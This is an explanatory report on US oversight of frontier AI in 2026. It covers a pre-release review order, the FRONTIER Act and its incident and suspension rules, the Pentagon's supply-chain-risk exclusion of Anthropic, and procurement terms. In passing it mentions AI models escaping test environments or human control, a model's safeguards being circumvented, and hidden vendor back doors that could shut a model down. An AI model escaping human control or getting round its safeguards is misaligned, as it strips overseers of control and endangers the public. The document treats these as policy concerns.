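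President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes a shift since then from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's own order brought back early government oversight of models, without the duty to report. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process with four steps:

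1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A provider can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The provider can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
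4. The provider and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a provider plans a public launch on September 1 and wants to give its partners two weeks of exclusive access first, it would have to hand the model over to the government by July 19 to allow the full 30 days. The order does not limit how long the partners' exclusive access can last.

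The threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though the 2023 definition would have included it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that providers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, because the criteria are classified. It also expects foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a provider could train its model to score low on a published test. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already work with classified material, assess the tests independently. It also recommends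 that the government publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about the tests.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The export letter to Anthropic therefore didn't violate the order, although it fitted badly with a voluntary approach. A provider also couldn't sue under the order if a review took 60 days, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

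### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the agencies were still designing the process. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

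OpenAI complied the next day with a limited preview. It said publicly that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that limiting access to the best American models could undercut the president's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

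The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that on July 7 the government gave the company a "green light" and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

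### The framework finalized in August

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4, officials presented the framework to companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration has not published the framework, although only the tests and the threshold are classified. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

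Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. If that account is right, the framework may cover more than the order's cyber threshold, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. It is narrower in that it excludes open models, and it disclaims any restriction on them after release.

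During the 30-day review, fewer employees would have access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so these security measures would apply late in development, and a thief could steal the weights months earlier.

It is unclear which companies have used the final framework. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 in June and July preceded it, so that case shows how officials behaved without agreed rules rather than how the rules work. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House says participation is voluntary.

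Smaller companies complain that providers who attended the August meeting can plan their next releases around the secret rules, while competitors have to guess whether the rules will apply to them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for publication in September. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments.

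### Whether the review is licensing in fact

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner had already argued that the review process amounts to licensing. The government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and influences when the public does. Companies considering whether to refuse know what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that no single step creates a license but argues that together they do.

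The release of GPT-5.6 fits this account well. OpenAI said it disliked the limited release but went along with it, two weeks after Anthropic had switched off its models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also hinted at such pressure in testimony to Congress in July.

But the evidence of coercion is more mixed than Conner suggests. Axios reports that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic order, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation. The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release, and by Sacks's account officials acted because Anthropic refused a later request to fix or withdraw it. If he is right, the episode is better evidence that providers risk government action by refusing such a request than by declining a review.

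The main evidence against Conner's argument is the order's text and the White House's repeated statements that companies are free to release what they like. The argument is about closed frontier models, so it isn't tested by releases of open models, which are exempt, or by releases from the many companies with less advanced systems that will probably never enter the process. A provider would test it by releasing a closed frontier model without review and suffering no consequences, but no clear case of that has come to light.

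Unlike a company that operates an imaging satellite without a license, a provider that skips the review doesn't break the law, so the review isn't licensing in the strict legal sense. To punish the provider, the government would need some other power, and BIS's power over hosted access is doubtful. An export license requirement also can't stop a provider from serving Americans in the United States if the provider can identify them, which Anthropic could not do.

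For the few companies with closed frontier models, though, the review probably works much like a license, and a poor one, because it has no published criteria or appeal and passing it offers little protection. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing and still lost 18 days of sales. Ropes & Gray also says that once most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, joining can become the expected standard of care, and a provider that stayed out might have to justify that choice in court after an accident.

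Conner concedes that restricting Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. His main worry is favoritism. Nothing in the order would prevent one hypothetical he gives, in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

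### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors. It would regulate frontier models by statute, though it uses a different category from the June order and does not require government review before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer's duties then depend on its size over the previous 36 months:

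| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and register with Commerce |
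| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | The same, plus hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether its risk controls are adequate |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Incidents would include theft of weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The commentary reads "loss of control" as including any escape from a test environment. It also criticizes the bill for giving officials no power to demand documents, leaving them to rely on what the developer chose to report.

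Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escape from human control.

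According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day.

This would give the government more power than an export letter does, since it could stop Americans from using a model and even stop the developer from using it internally. It would also give the developer protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The bill makes Section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented Lutnick's letter, because he cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain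 the models. Commerce could argue that this is a different ground and that it can still use its export powers.

The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, including California's SB 53. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that committees voted on over the summer had reached the House floor. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends.

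Other proposals address some of the same issues. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The Congressional Research Service also lists a 2025 civil rights bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. None of these proposals would put the NSA's classified threshold into law.

### A small model that is good at hacking

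The June order and the FRONTIER Act would often cover different models. Suppose a company trains a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate. The company then uses another 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning that rewards the model for breaking into practice networks. The total is about a tenth of 10^26 operations, but the model finds serious software flaws better than most human experts do.

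The model would fit the 2023 definition, which included automated hacking, but the company would have had nothing to report because the interim threshold was 10^26. Under the June order, the NSA could find the model covered, whatever its size. The August framework makes this less certain. The company could argue that a model with one outstanding skill doesn't have "state-of-the-art capabilities", and it could avoid the category by publishing the weights.

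The FRONTIER Act would not cover this model. The company would not have to report its theft, and the Secretary couldn't use Section 8 to suspend it, even during an attack on hospitals. The bill lets Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it, though training methods keep getting more efficient. The Canary Institute would reverse that rule. Cutting the threshold to a twentieth would cover this model, but also many others with no unusual skill at hacking.

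Conversely, the FRONTIER Act could cover a model that the June order would not. An example would be a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, without access to classified information, and so can secure the weights from the first day. A capability test comes later and depends on the testers' skill. But compute is a poor reason to delay a release, because it doesn't show whether the model can do anything dangerous. It would make more sense to use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which releases the government should try to delay.

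Ball (2025), writing with Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed another option, which is to regulate large AI developers themselves instead of particular models or uses. Such a rule could cover a small hacking model if OpenAI or Google built it. The FRONTIER Act only partly follows this approach. It classifies developers by revenue and spending, but the safety framework it requires has to cover only their frontier models, so it could leave out a small model even if the largest company built it.

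Neither approach would help if the hacking model came from a startup with 30 employees and $20 million. The NSA's test could identify that model as dangerous, but only if the startup volunteered it for review.

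## The vendor as a "supply chain risk"

A pre-release review covers one model at a time, but procurement law also lets an agency exclude a supplier. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and it is still in force.

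### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global market in information technology left military systems open to attack. Only the Pentagon can use it. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads more generally a similar power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the first statute in detail, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) does the same for the second. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

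| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or its data |
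| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | Congressional committees get an account of the less intrusive measures considered | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use in the agency's work |
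| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Both statutes allow the government to exclude a company as a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude in targeting software and payroll software that it builds for the Pentagon, and also in its own marketing department. Section 3252 could cover the targeting software, since it is part of a weapon. Section 4713 could cover the payroll software too. Neither statute lets the Pentagon dictate what the marketing department uses.

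Section 3252 does not provide the hearing that contractors usually get when the government wants to suspend or debar them, presumably because Congress expected the targets to be hostile foreigners with no right to one. It relies on internal checks instead. Pentagon regulations require certain officials to make a joint recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

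### From a contract dispute to an exclusion

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

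In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

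Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

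The paperwork came afterwards. On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to defense contractors. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the § 4713 determination itself on March 19.

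Anthropic had already sued on March 9, in California over § 3252 and in the D.C. Circuit over § 4713. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict". Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon work.

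Hegseth reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition to make sure the court could review that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit combined the two petitions.

### Which designation stands

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the § 3252 designation was unlawful and that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. Her ruling also covered Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government's lawyers conceded had no statutory basis, and most of the agencies that had cut ties with Anthropic on Trump's order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

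On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon, leaving the § 4713 exclusion in place. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. The ruling did not revive the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban or the ban on commercial dealings. The Treasury Department could lawfully buy Claude again, and a shipbuilder may use it to keep its own accounts but not to design a destroyer for the Navy.

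On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

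### The majority's argument

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Their reading of the statute and the facts comes to this:

1. A product poses a supply chain risk if any person may manipulate it so as to deny its use, even with good motives.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude.
3. Those restrictions have stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested.
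4. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to find that Claude poses a risk the statute covers.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, says the majority defined the two main verbs, "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

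The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had written "an adversary" eight years earlier. It also put "maliciously" before only one verb, which suggests that a person could commit the other listed acts without malice.

Nobody disputes the second premise. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's own descriptions of its training, including a "constitution" used to teach Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm and respect privacy. The company has also trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

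The third premise is true but does not fully support the majority's conclusion. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon, by contrast, was using Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security work.

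The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny reports that press accounts in the record linked this exchange to the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. But he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to prevent Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The episode gives reason to question the company's attitude, but it doesn't show a trained restriction blocking a task.

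The majority had to explain how Anthropic's past refusals pointed to a future risk when the company can't change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts or shut the model down, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This concern is reasonable, because tests won't reveal everything a model might do and an army that never updated its models would fall behind. But it applies equally to every other provider. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao used almost the same phrase at oral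 argument as a reason to uphold the exclusion.

### The findings and the missing notice

Beyond the definition, § 4713 required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. One option would have been to keep Claude for tasks such as logistics, where neither of Anthropic's two limits matters. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of checking how each contractor used Claude. This makes the requirement fairly easy to meet, because narrow measures nearly always take more checking than a complete ban.

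Hegseth had also skipped advance notice, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless. Anthropic received the supporting materials on March 19 and responded, but Hegseth refused in June to reconsider, so the judges saw no reason to think that an earlier response would have helped. This reasoning is generous to Hegseth. He had ended his February post with "This decision is final," and a company has a better chance of persuading an official before he has committed himself in public.

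### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute. The statute's list begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions and ends with "or otherwise manipulate", so she took "manipulate" to mean something of the same kind as the earlier items. She read § 4713 to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". According to CCIA, she also relied on the legislative history, which she took to show that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors".

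Henderson's reading gives the word "otherwise" some meaning. If "manipulate" means only to control a product's design, every manufacturer manipulates everything it makes, and Congress had little need to mention sabotage. A software company that limits a license to 500 users would be controlling its product so as to decline to allow use by the 501st. The majority could answer that no Secretary would find it necessary for national security to exclude the company over that. That is true, but the limit then comes from the Secretary's judgment, to which the majority defers heavily, rather than from the definition.

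Her reading also has a drawback, because it would leave the Pentagon without this power against a vendor that openly plans to make its next model useless in combat. The Pentagon could still stop buying from that vendor, but it would have to use other rules to remove the product from contractors' systems.

Henderson also worried that whichever vendor replaces Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

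### The finding of retaliation

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the same dispute mainly as a free speech question. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway.

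Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". One of several reasons Michael's memo gave for the rising risk was that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the Pentagon had not behaved as though it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. By April, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency was deploying the company's Mythos model.

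The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying anything in public. Lin didn't believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract permitted. Lin reasoned that, if so, accepting the terms would not have protected the company. Her second point is weaker than her first, because the refusal might have destroyed the Pentagon's trust even if signing the contract would not have restored it.

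Lin held that § 3252 targets covert acts and that a vendor does not become an adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any in his determination or his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. The rationale had also changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

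Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, holding that the company had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts reached opposite results because the statutes are worded differently. It is much easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary", and to say that it manipulates Claude than that it subverts a military system. Both courts could be right about the statute each applied. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

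The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin held that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive. The rulings differ partly because Lin was judging a wider set of actions. A contract dispute with the Pentagon is a plausible reason for an exclusion from Pentagon work, but it does little to explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a military supplier's marketing department could not buy it.

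Even there, the contract dispute doesn't fully explain why Hegseth used a security designation. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The government told Lin that this would not have removed Claude from contractors' systems. She answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem, and that ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a debarred company. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude, and the government would first need grounds to debar Anthropic. So the government's concern about contractors was real, even if its lawyers thought of it late.

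The courts also disagreed about whether a hearing after the decision was enough. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled in favor of the Chinese company Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". It held that the Pentagon must give notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label, unless it can show a particular need for speed. Lin applied that rule to Anthropic and found no urgency, but Katsas and Rao accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The company has a good point, because the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the products it said it urgently had to exclude.

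### Three vendors

Suppose three American companies each sell a model to the Pentagon. The first has hidden a back door that lets its engineers shut the model down remotely. The second trains its model to refuse to choose human targets and explains this in its manual. The third sells a model that will attempt any task, but its contract prohibits use for targeting, and the company would stop supplying new versions if the Pentagon broke the contract.

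| Vendor | § 3252, as Lin reads it | § 4713, as the majority reads it | § 4713, as Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden back door | Covered if an adversary could use it | Covered | Covered |
| Open refusals | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Usage policy only | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

The first company may have built its back door only to fix faults, but that purpose doesn't help it much under § 3252, because the adversary need not be the vendor. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the back door could use it to shut down the model in wartime.

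The second company closely resembles Anthropic as the D.C. Circuit majority described it. Whether it counts as a supply chain risk depends on whether it matters that the company is open about its refusals. If it hid them from the Pentagon and let soldiers discover them in battle, Henderson might well agree that it was a supply chain risk.

The third company is harder to classify, and in some ways it is closer to the real Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit", and the company had no technical means to enforce it. A contract term does not change how a model works, and the majority emphasized restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. But § 4713 also covers a product's distribution and maintenance. If "manipulate" means control and "deny" means decline to allow, a vendor that withholds the next version is controlling distribution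 to deny use. Henderson understood the majority's rule to cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" on how a product functions.

Under that rule, the third company could avoid the definition by giving up its right to withhold new versions. It could then enforce its usage policy only by suing the Pentagon for damages.

### When a safety feature is a security risk

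Taken literally, the majority's definition covers Claude's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, because Anthropic designed the model to refuse. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, and a court might not accept that finding when the refused function would help someone commit mass murder. But the definition does not distinguish restrictions that prevent disasters from those that obstruct lawful military work.

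The leading providers all train their models to refuse some requests, so most general-purpose models probably meet the definition. Officials would then decide which vendors to exclude. They could overlook one company's refusals for years and treat a competitor's as a threat after a disagreement over price or politics. The First Amendment is supposed to prevent officials from excluding a vendor over politics, but the vendor would have trouble proving its case in the D.C. Circuit if the Pentagon could also point to a contract term the vendor had rejected.

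The ruling also gives providers a reason to disclose less. The majority used Anthropic's published account of its training, and its executives' explanations in court, as evidence that the company manipulates Claude. If a company had trained the same refusals into its model without describing them, it would have been harder to exclude, although the Pentagon would have had more reason to fear surprises from that company.

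Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool that a mission depends on. Commanders need to know what their equipment will do, which is a good reason to insist on a list of a model's refusals, test it thoroughly, and buy another model if the restrictions are unacceptable, but a weaker reason to treat a vendor that has announced its restrictions like one that has hidden a back door.

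Two departments made nearly opposite complaints about Anthropic within a few months. In March the Pentagon objected that the company might stop Claude from doing what the military wanted. In June Commerce restricted Fable 5 after someone found a way around its safeguards. A provider can try to satisfy both departments by selling a tightly restricted model to the public and a looser one to the military. Anthropic had already done that with Claude Gov, and the Pentagon excluded the company over the two limits that remained.

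A provider with no government customers can ignore § 4713, but many providers sell to businesses without knowing which of them do defense work. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is outside the Pentagon's supply chain.

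## Contract terms and compelled supply

The government rarely excludes a provider. More often the two disagree over the terms of a sale, and the provider starts with an advantage because procurement rules normally let it sell to agencies on much the same terms as to commercial customers. In 2026 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many other agencies buy through, each tried to remove that advantage. The Pentagon also threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

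### What commercial status gives the vendor

The FAR defines a commercial product as one "of a type" that the public or businesses customarily use for nongovernmental purposes, and that has been sold or offered to them. The definition of commercial services is similar. Hosted access to a general-purpose model easily fits within these definitions. Minor changes for a government customer don't remove a product from the commercial category, but a version heavily tuned for intelligence analysts might fall outside it.

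An agency that buys a commercial product usually accepts the vendor's standard license. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains that the government typically gets only the intellectual property rights in that license, to the extent that the license is consistent with federal law. Federal law rules out some common terms, such as a promise to cover all of the vendor's legal costs, because officials can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. It doesn't rule out an ordinary usage policy, so if a provider forbids all its customers to use a model for tracking individuals, an agency that buys on standard terms accepts that ban too.

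Commercial status only determines which side has to ask for a change in terms, so the agency can still negotiate different terms or buy from another supplier.

### Security duties and model weights

A provider that hosts a model for federal agencies generally must either get authorization from FedRAMP, the government's common security review for cloud services, or run the model on a cloud that already has it. Defense contracts, except those solely for off-the-shelf products, also include clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. The clause requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified defense information under a federal standard with 110 requirements and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors meet the standard, through self-assessment in some cases and outside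 assessors in others.

The Department of Defense is reorganizing these rules as part of the wider rewrite of federal procurement regulation. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells contracting officers to use revised text on information security and supply chain security.

All of these duties apply to government information and the systems that hold it, so they protect model weights only incidentally. Suppose a provider runs one copy of its model in a FedRAMP-authorized cloud and keeps another in the cluster where it trained the model. The cloud's access controls protect the first copy, because a thief who could reach it might also reach an agency's prompts. The second copy is equally valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but none of the three schemes would normally require the provider to protect it, because the training cluster holds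 no government data and the provider made the weights before it had the contract.

If the provider trains a version of its model on the Navy's controlled maintenance manuals, however, the new weights are probably defense information themselves, since the provider made them under the contract and they may reveal what the manuals contain. GSA's March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went further. The government would have owned any model that a provider fine-tuned for it, and the provider would have had to treat that model as the government's confidential information and delete its copies when the contract ended. The provider would have kept the base model, without any new duty to secure it.

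### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that, as Lawfare reports, directed officials to include standard "any lawful use" language in all Defense Department AI contracts within 180 days. Under this term, the law rather than the vendor's usage policy limits what the military may do with a model.

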